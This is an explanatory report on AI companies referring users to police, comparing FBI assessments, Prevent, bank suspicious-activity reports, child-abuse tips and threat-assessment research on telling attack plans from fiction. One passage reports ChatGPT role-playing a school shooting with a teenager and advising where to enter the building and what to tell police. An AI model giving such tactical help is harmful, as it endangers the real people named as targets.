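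The FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments between 2018 and 2024, according to GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026). Nearly all looked into particular activities and the people involved in them, and 14 percent of those became investigations. FBI officials told GAO that many of the leads were not credible. Of the assessments that did not become investigations, agents closed 63 percent within 60 days, but nearly 40,000 lasted longer.

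An early count gave a lower rate of about 4 percent, although more than 3,000 of the assessments were still open. emptywheel's *Are 95% of People Investigated Under New Guidelines Innocent* (2011) reported that the FBI had told Senator Russ Feingold it had begun 11,667 such assessments and opened 427 investigations from them. The later rate may be higher because tips improved, or because agents became more selective about opening assessments or more willing to open investigations.

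Opening an investigation does not show that a plot existed. The Cato Institute's *FBI Assessments First Amendment Surveillance Nightmare* points out that GAO did not count how many assessments led to convictions. Cato is also alarmed that the FBI turned 48 percent of its "sensitive" assessments into investigations, because such assessments involve politicians, journalists, religious groups and others whose speech the Constitution protects. One less troubling possibility is that agents open sensitive assessments only when the evidence is already fairly strong, because they need extra approval to do so.

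Other FBI figures suggest that assessments rarely uncover a planned attack. Between 2015 and 2018 the FBI arrested 65 people who had expressed an intent to carry out an ideological attack in the United States and had named at least a general target or method. That is about 16 arrests a year, compared with nearly 18,000 assessments a year in GAO's slightly later period, or roughly one arrest for every 1,100 assessments. The comparison is crude, because assessments also cover ordinary federal crimes and the 65 were all "homegrown violent extremists", the FBI's term for people in the United States who are inspired by foreign jihadist groups but not directed by them. Yet even if there were ten times as many planned attacks, only about 1 percent of assessments would concern one. The FBI therefore seems to act on probabilities close to Cheney's one percent, but its first response is usually to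 search records or ask questions.

A low threshold does not help if agents misjudge the reports they receive. The FBI had assessed or investigated several attackers and closed their cases before they attacked, including Omar Mateen, who killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. In 2017 the bureau reviewed the terrorism assessments it had closed over three years and found that 6 percent needed more work. Nearly 40 percent of those went unaddressed for another 18 months, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Efforts* (2020). When agents looked again, they opened some new investigations. The inspector general also found that the FBI was receiving a large influx of tips and had no thorough strategy for telling terrorists from people with mental illnesses.

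### Prevent

Britain's Prevent programme tries to steer people away from terrorism before they commit a crime. Since 2015, schools, universities, councils, prisons, health bodies and the police in England and Wales have had a legal duty to consider the need to keep people from being drawn into terrorism. Members of the public can also make referrals. Anyone making a referral needs only a concern that the person may be susceptible to radicalisation. The police screen each referral and pass some to a Channel panel, where local officials decide whether to offer support such as mentoring.

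The programme received a record 10,293 referrals in the year to September 2025, 39 percent more than the year before, according to Rennolds (2026), in *Extreme right-wing ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme*. Panels discussed 2,159 cases and adopted 1,810, about 18 percent of referrals. ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025* reports that Channel is voluntary and that only 56 percent of the people in adopted cases agreed to take part, so around one referral in ten led to support that the person accepted.

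The share adopted was lower until 2024, averaging 9 percent. Most of the increase comes from a new counting method that includes cases before the person has consented, according to the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025).

Referrals that never reach a panel can still do some good. Of the 6,999 that were closed before reaching one in the year to March 2025, officials directed 62 percent to other services, mainly schools, health services and councils. The benefit may often be small, however, because many schools that report a pupil to the counter-terrorism police end up handling the problem themselves. The Children's Commissioner for England found that officials sent at least 65 percent of closed cases referred by schools and colleges back to education. In 93 percent of the returned cases, no panel had discussed the child.

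According to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*, 818 people, or 8 percent of the total, were referred to Prevent for a fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks, and more than half of all referrals involved no identified ideology. Of those referred, the 818 are most like the users an AI detector might flag. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against Prevent, quotes a warning from Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that the programme is "becoming saturated with non-ideological cases" that would often do better with health or education services.

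But the programme's best-known failure was a case of that kind. Between 2019 and 2021, Prevent received three referrals about a boy's interest in school shootings and terrorist attacks. Officials found no fixed ideology and closed the case, which a later government review concluded was premature. In July 2024 he killed three girls at a dance class in Southport. Publicity about the murders then helped raise referrals to a record high, much as OpenAI's referrals rose after Tumbler Ridge. But referring more people would not have corrected the decision to close the attacker's case.

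In a ministerial statement, *Prevent Statistics 2025* (UK Parliament, 2025), the British government says Prevent has helped nearly 6,000 people move away from radicalisation since 2015. In the year to March 2025, 85 percent of the adopted cases that closed ended with no remaining concern about radicalisation. Some of those people may never have been at risk, since panels also adopt cases to find out whether someone is at risk. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many attacks the programme prevented, if any.

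### Bank reports

Banks send far more reports than schools or police forces. An American bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when it suspects, or has reason to suspect, that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. In Britain, bank employees can go to prison for failing to report a suspicion of money laundering. The English Court of Appeal ruled in 2006 that suspicion requires only a more than fanciful possibility, which is arguably a lower threshold than Cheney's one percent.

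American institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Britain received about 870,000 in the year to March 2024.

In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, published figures from 19 of its members. Their systems raised about 16 million alerts in a year, from which the banks filed some 640,000 SARs. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of the SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The group wants lighter duties for its members, so it has a motive to publicise a low number. The number is also a poor measure of use, because an investigator can find a SAR in FinCEN's database and build a case on it without contacting the bank.

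In a 2020 report, GAO estimated that 72 percent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used reports from financial institutions in investigations between 2015 and 2018. This is compatible with the 4 percent figure, because most investigators may find something useful in a database of millions of reports even if nobody opens most of them.

### Why fines can make reports useless

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) explains how a bank can report too much. Its model has one bank, one government and one transaction, which may or may not be money laundering.

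First the bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it gets a signal, right more often than not, that the transaction is suspicious or normal. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate on that basis. It fines the bank if it discovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an honest customer.

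Suppose 1 percent of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90 percent of the time. Out of 10,000 transactions, 1,080 look suspicious, and 90 of these are laundering. The other 8,920 look normal, but 10 of these are laundering too. If the bank reports only the suspicious ones, 8.3 percent of its reports are correct and the government knows which transactions to investigate.

Even a transaction that looks normal has about a 0.11 percent chance of being laundering, so by staying silent the bank risks a fine. It will report the transaction anyway if

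$$\beta_0 \times I_0 \times F > c$$

where β₀ is that 0.11 percent chance, *I*₀ is the chance that the government uncovers laundering nobody has reported, *F* is the fine and *c* is the cost of filing. If *I*₀ is 5 percent and a report costs $100 to file, the bank will report everything once the fine exceeds about $1.8 million. It then files 10,000 reports, of which 1 percent are correct. That is the same as the rate among all transactions, so the government learns nothing from receiving a report.

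A very low fine does not work either, because the bank won't pay for monitoring. As fines rise from zero, the number of successful prosecutions first rises and then falls. In the model, a government that receives a report on everything catches no more launderers than one that receives no reports.

Takáts also concluded that fines should be lower when laundering does more harm. The government investigates serious crimes more thoroughly, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught, and the same fine puts more pressure on it to report. His other remedies include a period in which banks with a good reporting record face no fines, and a small fee for each report, so that banks bear some of the cost of investigators' time.

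His evidence from the United States fits the model but does not prove it. Banks' yearly filings grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, as fines became much heavier. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then fell, though prosecutors may have had other priorities after 11 September. FinCEN's complaints are stronger evidence, since it said that banks were filing reports to protect themselves whether or not the conduct was suspicious. One bank reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

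Italian data point the other way. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This fits Takáts's model if the banks had been reporting too little, because more pressure should then produce more useful reports.

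American regulators have since tried to reduce needless filing. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking agencies advised banks that they need not file a SAR merely because a customer's transactions come close to $10,000, the amount above which banks must report cash. They also said a bank need not write down its reasons for not filing. Both changes make it safer for a bank not to file, as Takáts recommended, but it will take time to see whether banks trust that they are safer.

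### Reports of child abuse online

When American technology companies learn of apparent child sexual abuse material, they must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The law does not require them to search for it, though many do. The CyberTipline received about 36 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the drop came from companies combining related incidents into one report.

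OpenAI sends the CyberTipline roughly 300 reports for every referral it makes to the police about violence. One reason for the gap is that an image of child sexual abuse is itself illegal and software can often recognise it if it is already known, whereas a question about emergency exits is legal and software cannot determine with certainty why someone asked it.

Even with such strong evidence, the police struggle to decide which reports to investigate first. Researchers at Stanford interviewed people throughout the system for a 2024 study and found that two reports can look much alike when one would lead to a child who is being abused and the other nowhere. Companies often leave out details about the suspect or fail to say that an image is a widely shared meme. If a company does not state that an employee has looked at a file, investigators may need a warrant to open it. According to the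 study, an estimated 5 to 8 percent of reports lead to an arrest.

| System | Share of reports taken further | Meaning of "taken further" |
|---|---|---|
| FBI assessments | 14% | Agents opened an investigation |
| Prevent | About 18% | A panel adopted the case |
| SARs from large US banks | 4% (median) | Law enforcement contacted the bank |
| CyberTipline | 5–8% (estimate) | Police made an arrest |

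These percentages aren't directly comparable, because an arrest for child abuse is a much more demanding test than a phone call to a bank. The figures for FBI assessments also leave out tips that agents dismissed without opening an assessment, so the true share of tips that lead to an investigation is lower.

### The case for collecting weak reports

Defenders of these systems say a report can become useful years after someone files it. The FBI's experience gives some support for this. During its review of closed assessments, some field offices ran new database checks on people they had already cleared. They found fresh incriminating information about a few and reopened their cases. The bureau's lawyers had advised against checking everyone again because it could infringe the civil liberties of people agents had already investigated properly.

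Weak reports may also deter criminals. Takáts notes that American law deliberately leaves "suspicious" vague so that launderers cannot learn exactly what to avoid. The $10,000 rule for cash is precise, and launderers avoid it by splitting their deposits, although this slows them down. OpenAI's flexible criteria might make plotters similarly unsure of what they can safely type, but nobody has measured the deterrent effect.

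Sometimes a single report does stop an attack. In early 2011 Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Texas, ordered phenol, which can be used to make explosives. The supplier, Carolina Biological Supply, found the order suspicious and told the FBI, and a freight company separately alerted the police. Agents searched his flat and found other bomb ingredients and notes about possible targets. A jury convicted him of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, and he received a life sentence.

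This was a success for reporting on suspicion, since the companies had no proof of a plot. The grounds for suspicion were unusually good, because few private individuals order concentrated phenol and the supplier knew its trade well enough to recognise an odd customer. Agents also had time to follow up its single report. A great many people, by contrast, ask chatbots about crowds, locks and past attacks.

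### What carries over to AI conversations

The incentive to over-report applies most directly to AI companies. OpenAI faces lawsuits over a user it did not report, while most people it reports wrongly will never find out or will have little chance of winning damages. The lawsuits therefore act like the fines in Takáts's model, and a legal duty to report that punished only missed cases would strengthen their effect. An AI company also has reasons besides fines to care about an attack, including its reputation and its employees' consciences. These make it less likely to stop monitoring if penalties are low, but they could also lead it to report too much.

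The collapse in Takáts's model depends on a report being a simple yes or no. A provider can avoid that by sending the police its estimate of the danger, the full conversation and what its reviewers have already ruled out. Officers would still have to read the weak referrals, as detectives already do with CyberTipline reports.

At present, volume is a smaller problem for AI referrals than for bank reports. If all of OpenAI's more than 800 referrals a year went to the FBI, they would add roughly 5 percent to its yearly assessments. The 2,140 reports in the example with 1.2 billion users would add about 12 percent. But if the provider in that example sent its 1.2 million flags to the FBI without human review, the bureau would receive nearly 70 times as many cases as it now assesses in a year.

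A chatbot user may state his intentions outright, which gives a reviewer at an AI company an advantage over a bank. But the reviewer may have only the messages and an email address, whereas a teacher who refers a pupil to Prevent usually knows him, his friends and his family, and can notice if he is getting worse.

Prevent's panels can refer a troubled teenager to a doctor or back to his school, and most referrals end in a similar way. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly contact the police or the FBI, who are less suited to helping someone who is lonely or ill. If AI referrals resemble Prevent's, most will concern people who don't need police attention, and some of those people will need help that the police can't give.

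## How have mass-casualty plots been discovered?

Members of the public have exposed far more mass-casualty plots than automated searches have. Usually a friend, relative or classmate heard about the plan and told someone. But the main studies all cover years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they don't include any plots that a chatbot company discovered.

### Terrorist plots

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) collected publicly known terrorist plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009. It included only plots intended to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure, and left out hoaxes and cases that ended in acquittal. Of the 86 plots, attackers carried out 18 and the authorities stopped 68. For each plot the authorities stopped, the study recorded the first clue that led them to suspect terrorism.

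| First clue | Foiled plots |
|---|---|
| Link to known or suspected terrorists | 17 |
| Tip from the public about a specific plot | 12 |
| Plotter approached an informant or undercover agent | 12 |
| Investigation of another crime | 12 |
| Report of suspicious activity | 10 |
| Internet monitoring | 3 |
| Threat made directly to the target | 2 |

The public and federal law enforcement each noticed the first clue in 20 of the plots, state and local police in 15, and intelligence agencies in 13. The intelligence figure is probably too low because agencies keep some successes secret. Ordinary policing did surprisingly well. In six cases officers were investigating crimes that terrorists often commit beforehand, such as robbery or counterfeiting, and in another six they came across the plot by accident during something like a traffic stop.

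The man who asked about the concert hall did something close to scouting a target. Only one of the 68 plots was discovered through a report of possible scouting, which surprised the researchers because scouting gets so much attention. None was discovered through a report of someone stockpiling weapons, although searches often found weapons later.

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) also found that the authorities seldom stop a plot by linking subtle clues. They usually have precise information about particular people, most often from local or domestic investigators. In the study by Strom and colleagues, connections to other investigations or to intelligence databases triggered only three of the 68 full investigations.

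Two reviews in 2014 found that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of American telephone records did little to help terrorism investigations. New America, a Washington think tank, examined 225 terrorism cases and found that the programme had helped to start at most 1.8 percent of them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. The records showed who called whom but not what they said, so these findings are weak evidence about whether software that reads conversations could find plots.

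### Leakage

Many would-be attackers tell someone about their intentions, which threat-assessment specialists call leakage. The U.S. Secret Service (2021) studied 67 plots against American schools that failed between 2006 and 2018. In every one, a bystander, often another student, noticed worrying behaviour and reported it. At least one plotter had talked or written about the plan in 94 percent of the plots, according to Gaggle, which sells monitoring software to schools.

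Leakage was also the usual reason the plots failed. According to Rave Mobile Safety's *U.S Secret Service Analysis Shows Plots Against Schools Shared Ahead of Time*, 50 of the 67 were discovered because of it. ABC Audio's *‘Targeted violence’ against schools preventable* (2021) describes a 17-year-old who made videos about killing more people than earlier attackers had and showed a friend a map of schools. The friend reported him to the police.

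The 94 percent figure exaggerates how often plotters leak, because a plot that nobody heard about was less likely to be discovered and enter the study. Completed attacks give a better estimate. According to *Report spotlights key common factor in foiled school shootings* (2021), 77 percent of school attackers had told others about their plans. The comparison is still imperfect, since the 67 plots involved 100 people and a plot with two members has two people who might talk. Taken at face value, though, the figures suggest that plotters who tell nobody are less likely to be stopped. If the authorities stopped half of all school plots, they would stop about 55 percent of those that leaked and 21 percent of those that didn't.

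Someone who talks about an attack may be very unlikely to carry it out, even if most attackers leak their plans. Suppose one student in a million is planning an attack, 77 percent of such students mention it, and one in 1,000 other students says something similar as a joke or in anger. About one in 1,300 students who make such a remark would then be planning an attack. A friend can often make a better estimate because he knows whether the student jokes like this every week or has recently got hold of a gun.

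RAND, an American research organisation, studied mass attacks without limiting itself to schools or terrorism. Its researchers searched news reports and 27 databases for attacks and plots between 1995 and 2020 that endangered at least four people in a public place, according to RAND's *About the Mass Attacks Defense Toolkit*. They coded 640 cases. More than half of the plots failed before anyone got hurt, according to an excerpt from a RAND article published by Giving Compass. Reports from the public stopped almost two-thirds of the foiled plots, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Protecting Against Mass Attacks*. One tip came from a woman whose grandson had written about putting bombs under the bleachers and about how much his aim had improved.

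### What the studies can't count

Some foiled plots would have failed anyway. Strom and colleagues estimated that the United States was stopping about 80 percent of terrorist plots meant to cause casualties or destroy critical infrastructure. If half of the 68 plotters or groups would have given up or bungled the attack, the figure falls to about 65 percent. The researchers acknowledge that plots that ended on their own are probably underreported, so the data can't show how often that happens.

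RAND had a similar difficulty with schools. It counted a threat as a foiled plot if the police considered it credible, and there were so many such threats that its researchers included only a sample. Threats at schools usually reach the police because someone reports them. Including many of them would raise the public's share, which may partly explain why it was almost two-thirds in RAND's data and only 29 percent in the terrorism study.

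Informants also make the total number of foiled plots harder to trust. A man who asks an undercover agent for explosives may never have found anyone else to supply them, and an agent who keeps the conversation going may turn a fantasy into a plan. Twelve of the 68 foiled terrorist plots began with an approach to an informant or agent. The public noticed the first clue in 20 of the other 56, or 36 percent, so doubts about informants don't weaken the finding that public tips matter.

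Other successes in preventing attacks are missing from the data. Harvard's Belfer Center noted in a policy brief that intelligence successes get less publicity than failures and that several widely used terrorism databases omit foiled attacks. Private conversations are even harder to count. According to Giving Compass, earlier research found that people are much more likely to talk to a potential shooter themselves, or do nothing, than to report him. An uncle who persuades his nephew to hand over a rifle and see a doctor may prevent a massacre without any researcher hearing about it. No one knows how many people abandon plans for an attack because they expect to be caught.

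### What a chatbot hears

A chatbot might help most in discovering plots by people who plan alone. They were behind 35 of the 86 terrorist plots and carried out nearly 30 percent of those 35, while groups carried out 16 percent of theirs. Someone working alone has no accomplice who might turn him in and may not tell any of his friends, but he may still tell a chatbot.

Phoenix Ikner, a student who has pleaded not guilty to murder charges over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages in the year before the attack. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that dozens of the conversations showed he was lonely, aggrieved, suicidal and focused on extremist violence. On the morning of the shooting, he asked eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings over nearly three hours. He also asked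 when the student union was busiest. The attack, which killed two people and injured six, began about three minutes after his last question.

The concert-hall user could have asked the question about the student union. It is far more alarming after a year of messages about violence and suicide, and few friends would have seen so many such messages. But OpenAI would have had little time to act. Loneliness and suicidal thoughts are common among people who never hurt anyone, and the most specific questions came in the last few hours. Software would have had to flag those questions, an employee to read them and the police to act on them in a single morning, whereas Anthropic took four days to report the threat against its chief executive.

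A chatbot may also receive a warning that doesn't mention targets or tactics. Riedman's *ChatGPT advised school shooter before rural Minnesota attack* describes a 19-year-old former student who fired at people waiting for a school bus in December 2025, hit one of them, and then killed himself. He had asked ChatGPT whether he would go to heaven if he killed someone, repented and then killed himself. A friend who heard that question could have asked what was wrong, visited him or called his parents.

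Threat assessors, who judge whether people are moving towards violence, told Mother Jones in 2026 that they were seeing more high-risk cases involving chatbots, although only a few attacks had occurred. One with psychiatric expertise described about half a dozen recent cases and thought technical advice gave insecure people a feeling of power. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, described "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people look for validation from a chatbot and can assemble in minutes a plan they couldn't have made alone. Another cautioned that such cases don't prove that the technology alone can cause violence.

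These accounts are useful as early warnings, but most of the cases are confidential and nobody has counted them systematically. They also don't show that anyone discovered the cases through the chats. Threat assessors normally get involved after somebody has raised a concern, so a parent or teacher may have noticed the danger before investigators found the chats.

OpenAI's report about the Tennessee high-school student who appeared to be planning a shooting is closer to a case of a chatbot company discovering a plot. The outcome is unknown, so the company may have stopped an attack, exposed a fantasy or told the police about someone they were already watching. The student's classmates and teachers might have known things that OpenAI's reviewers didn't, such as whether he had a grievance against the school or could get a gun.

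A chatbot's information about a user can be very different from that of someone who knows him, as in the case of Darren Zhou, who threatened his former girlfriend in messages to ChatGPT. She had left him because of his erratic, jealous and controlling behaviour, and he then allegedly stalked her with calls and messages, according to Telegrafi's Albanian-language report, *Shkroi në ChatGPT planet për përdhunimin dhe vrasjen e ish-të dashurës*. His messages to ChatGPT contained detailed plans to kill her and a claim that he had bought several guns. His lawyer later said he owned none, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. Her account made the plan harder to dismiss as fiction, and his behaviour was more alarming in light of the plan. Zhou threatened one woman and her family, but investigators of a suspected massacre plot could combine evidence in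 the same way.

### Too few tips or too little follow-up?

Strom and colleagues found that clues had preceded seven of the 18 terrorist attacks that went ahead. In four cases the authorities didn't fully pursue the clue or failed to pass it to the right agency. Before a man tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, for example, his father had warned American officials about his extremist views. In the other three cases the attacker was already under investigation or court supervision, or had aroused suspicion at an airport. The researchers found no reported clue for the remaining 11 attacks, though some clues may have gone unreported.

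RAND's data also suggest that poor follow-up leads to more deaths. Hollywood (2022), in *Improving the Understanding of Mass Shooting Plots*, a progress report that RAND had not formally reviewed, associates higher-casualty attacks with "dropped balls" and recommends making one named person responsible for seeing each case through. An official whom Strom and colleagues interviewed similarly said that the challenge was using the information agencies already had, not gathering more.

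But the same studies suggest that people report too little. Most school attackers had told somebody, and people who worry about a potential shooter often don't tell the authorities. A chatbot company could report some of the threats that those people don't. It could also learn about some of the 23 percent of school attackers who, as far as investigators know, told nobody.

The best support for a low threshold comes from how the foiled terrorist plots were discovered. In 34 of the 68, the first clue wasn't enough to justify a full investigation, so the authorities had to pursue it before they could open one. If they had ignored every inconclusive clue, they might have missed half of the plots they stopped. But the study leaves out the equally thin clues that led nowhere, so it can't show whether one in ten thin clues was worth pursuing or one in 10,000.

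The record therefore gives a provider some reason to pass on weak evidence, provided someone will check it against what other people know. Suppose a reviewer estimates a 1 percent chance that the concert-hall user is a plotter, and the police find that his sister has already reported him for threatening to attack the hall. If such a report is 20 times as likely for a plotter as for an innocent user with a similar chat history, the chance rises to about 17 percent. If officers file the referral without looking for her report, the estimate stays at 1 percent and the two weak warnings about him remain unconnected.

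## Can an AI tell an attack plan from fiction, research or anger?

An AI can usually recognise what a message is about but has much more trouble judging whether the author will act on it. The 1 percent estimate for the concert-hall user depends on that second judgement. Threat assessors rely heavily on what a person has done offline, which a chatbot may never learn about.

### Making a threat and posing one

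Threat assessors distinguish between making a threat and posing one. A man who writes "I'll kill you all" to a school has made a threat, even if he lives abroad and owns no weapon. Someone can also pose a threat without making one, as when he studies the school's timetable and buys a rifle but says nothing.

In 2012 the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and three colleagues proposed eight "warning behaviours", acts that suggest a person's risk of violence is rising. According to *The role of warning behaviors in threat assessment*, these acts matter whether or not anyone has identified the target.

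*Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 257 people in the United States and Canada who admitted threatening someone between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 133 had gone on to commit or attempt violence and 124 had not. The percentages below are the shares of each group who reported each behaviour.

| Warning behaviour | Violent | Not violent | What a chat can show |
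|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway: research, planning or preparation | 68% | 19% | Questions about a target, but rarely a purchase or a visit |
| Fixation: preoccupation with a person or cause | 67% | 31% | A good deal, if the history is long enough |
| Identification: seeing oneself as a warrior or a past attacker | 62% | 16% | A good deal, unless the user is writing fiction |
| Novel aggression: a first violent act, as a test of ability | 62% | 15% | Only what the user admits |
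| Energy burst: more activity related to the target | 65% | 17% | Only the part that involves the chatbot |
| Leakage: telling a third party about the intent | 61% | 14% | What he tells the AI, but not what he tells friends |
| Last resort: desperation that leaves no alternative to violence | 61% | 19% | Often a plain statement |
| Direct threat to the target | 84% | 73% | Only a draft or a copy, unless the target is the AI company |

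The two groups differed little in their use of direct threats. Almond and colleagues also cite research in which terrorists who attacked had made direct threats less often than other people who worried the authorities. An AI can easily spot an explicit threat, but it may not be able to tell which few of the people making threats are dangerous. Because everyone in the survey had threatened somebody, the survey can't show how much more dangerous such people are than ordinary users.

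Last-resort language is probably the warning sign a chatbot is best placed to notice. Virginia DCJS, the state's criminal-justice agency, describes it as growing desperation, often after the loss of a partner or a job, in someone who has come to think that violence is justified. People may say such things to a chatbot. An energy burst is harder to notice because the agency's definition includes an increase in innocuous activities in the days or weeks before an attack, and most of those would take place outside the chat.

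A named target and access to weapons aren't separate items on Meloy's list, but assessors ask about both. A chat can show only what a user claims about them, and the claim may be false, as Darren Zhou's lawyer said of Zhou's claim about guns.

### How far to trust the warning signs

In the survey, preparation was 3.7 times as common among the violent threateners as among the others. If one in 1,000 users who make a threat went on to attack, and the same ratio held for them, evidence of preparation would raise the chance of an attack to about one in 270.

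A reviewer can't multiply the ratios for all eight behaviours, because people who show one tend to show several. Almond and colleagues found that once they knew about preparation, energy bursts and novel aggression, the other five behaviours did not significantly improve their predictions. Their model implies that the odds of violence were about 40 times as high for someone with all three as for someone with none. If someone who makes a threat and shows none of the three has a one in 1,000 chance of attacking, someone with all three has a chance of nearly 4 percent. But two of the three may leave little trace in a chat.

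These figures probably make the list look better than it is. "Violence" included shoving and spitting, and only 24 of the 133 reported an actual or attempted homicide. Participants also described their behaviour from memory, and those who had been violent may be more likely to remember what led up to it. In an earlier comparison involving school shooters, leakage did not distinguish the violent group.

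The TRAP-18, the best-studied instrument for assessing terrorism risk, combines the eight warning behaviours with ten slower-changing characteristics, such as a personal grievance. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of six such instruments. The TRAP-18's results had a pooled correlation of 0.62 with the outcomes (1 would be a perfect match), but this varied widely between studies.

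In all of those studies, the researchers already knew the outcome when they applied the instrument, and none tested whether it could forecast an attack. This matters because journalists and police search an attacker's life far more thoroughly than the life of someone who did nothing, so they find more warning signs. Assessors also agreed with one another less in one of the two field studies than in research settings. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues still think the instruments are useful checklists, but they advise against making important security decisions based on them alone.

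Meloy is more optimistic. In Justice Trends' *Dr. Reid Meloy*, he describes research on 125 lone-actor terrorists that mapped the order in which the signs appeared. They typically became fixated on a cause before they identified as soldiers for it. An AI that can read months of messages might notice such a sequence. But a sample of terrorists can't show how many people become fixated and go no further. *The Base Rate Study* began to address this by surveying 2,108 members of the public about supposed risk factors and comparing the respondents with 125 lone-actor terrorists.

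### Three pairs of people with the same question

The details in a question don't reliably show whether it comes from a novelist or someone planning an attack. Both might ask how long the police would take to reach a concert hall. The attacker needs an answer for a real building on a particular night, while the novelist could use an invented hall and may also want to know what the survivors would feel. But many novelists insist on accuracy, and an attacker can easily ask about survivors.

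A toxicologist and a poisoner might both ask which poisons a hospital's standard tests would miss. The toxicologist wants to order the right extra test, so she will probably go on to ask about laboratory methods, while the poisoner is more likely to ask where to buy a poison without leaving a record. A hospital account would be good evidence that the user is a toxicologist, but it wouldn't rule out a poisoner, because some poisoners work in hospitals.

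A frightened student and a would-be imitator are the hardest to tell apart, because fear can also lead a teenager to read about massacres every night for a month, which looks like fixation. Both may ask how a school gunman got into the building. A student who has just been through a lockdown drill may also want to know which rooms lock, while an imitator may praise the gunman or ask what he wore. Motives can also overlap, since a bullied student can be both frightened and angry.

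In each pair, the dangerous person can give the same explanation as the innocent one. Suppose 50 percent of innocent people who ask about the hall mention a novel, and 40 percent of plotters falsely mention one. Mentioning a novel would then lower the chance of a plot only from 1 percent to 0.8 percent.

Evidence is stronger when it is hard to fake. If 20 percent of innocent users had months of drafts in their accounts, and only 1 percent of plotters did, finding drafts would reduce the chance that a user is plotting from one in 100 to about one in 2,000. Chatbots have weakened this evidence too, because a plotter can use one to generate six chapters of a thriller in minutes.

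### A role-play in Texas and a diary in Florida

OpenAI's reviewers had more evidence about the Texas teenager than they would have about most users. According to Mint, he came home from school and asked ChatGPT to role-play a shooting there. Besides the map of the school and the pictures of himself with a gun, he uploaded photographs of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing, along with their boyfriends. ChatGPT played along for hours at a time. It advised him where to enter the building, told him whom he would meet and suggested what to say to the police.

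This suggests fixation and identification, both of which are on Meloy's list. He had a real target and seemed to have access to a gun. It is less clear that he was preparing an attack, because he told ChatGPT "let's fantasize" and much of the tactical advice came from the chatbot. A reviewer shouldn't treat ChatGPT's suggestions as evidence that he had worked out a plan himself, but by the end he had something close to one, regardless of who wrote it.

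Like a claim to be writing a novel, the word "fantasize" can be a cover story. A boy playing a vile game might use it, and so might a boy rehearsing an attack, perhaps sincerely at first. His parents or teachers might have known which he was. OpenAI's staff had only the conversation to judge from, and they reasonably disagreed.

In the Lee County case the messages were much shorter. After the threat to "shoot up" the sheriff's office, a second message at about 1.07 the next morning allegedly mentioned the new gun and said "This is 100% last chance I'm done", as Asianet Newsable reported from a local account of the arrest. The two messages contain a target, a claimed weapon and last-resort language. Anthropic's reviewer judged the threat credible, according to Business Today. Deputies detained her without incident.

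Her explanation, that she used Claude as a diary, could make the messages either more or less worrying. People who write for themselves have no reason to bluff, so a diary may be more honest than a threat meant to frighten someone. But people also write in anger about things they would never do. The mention of a gun was the most useful detail because the police could check it, whereas Anthropic's reviewer had only the conversation to go on.

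### The policeman and the librarian

In *United States v. Gilberto Valle* (2015), three Second Circuit judges had to decide whether a New York policeman had conspired to kidnap women or had only fantasised about it. Valle had spent his nights on a fetish website discussing with strangers how to abduct, torture, kill and eat women he knew. His wife found the messages and went to the authorities.

Eight to ten agents and about two prosecutors reviewed Valle's conversations with 24 people and judged 21 to be fantasy and three to be real. The lead agent testified that people in the first group said they were fantasizing, while those in the second gave names and details and said they were serious. A jury convicted Valle of conspiracy, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the appeal court agreed with the judge, two to one.

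The majority found no material difference between the two groups of chats. Both included photographs of real women, prices, dates and claims of surveillance. In the supposedly real chats, Valle agreed to kidnap three women on the same day: one in Manhattan, one in Ohio and one he would lure to India or Pakistan. He boasted of a human-sized oven he didn't own. He never learned his correspondents' real names, and he didn't give them the women's identifying details.

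Judge Straub dissented because he thought the jury could reasonably believe that Valle meant what he wrote. Valle had written a "blueprint" for abducting a former classmate, searched the internet for ways to kidnap someone, driven past the woman's workplace and had lunch with her. He had also told the correspondent that getting away with the kidnapping was an "absolute truth". The majority replied that Valle and the woman were old friends who met whenever he was in the area, and that he had brought his wife and baby to the lunch.

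An AI might have done better than the agents by comparing thousands of messages and noticing that Valle had promised to be in three places on one day. But it couldn't have learned from the chats that the oven didn't exist.

The judges were also applying the standard for a criminal conviction, so their decision doesn't mean that Valle's wife was wrong to report him.

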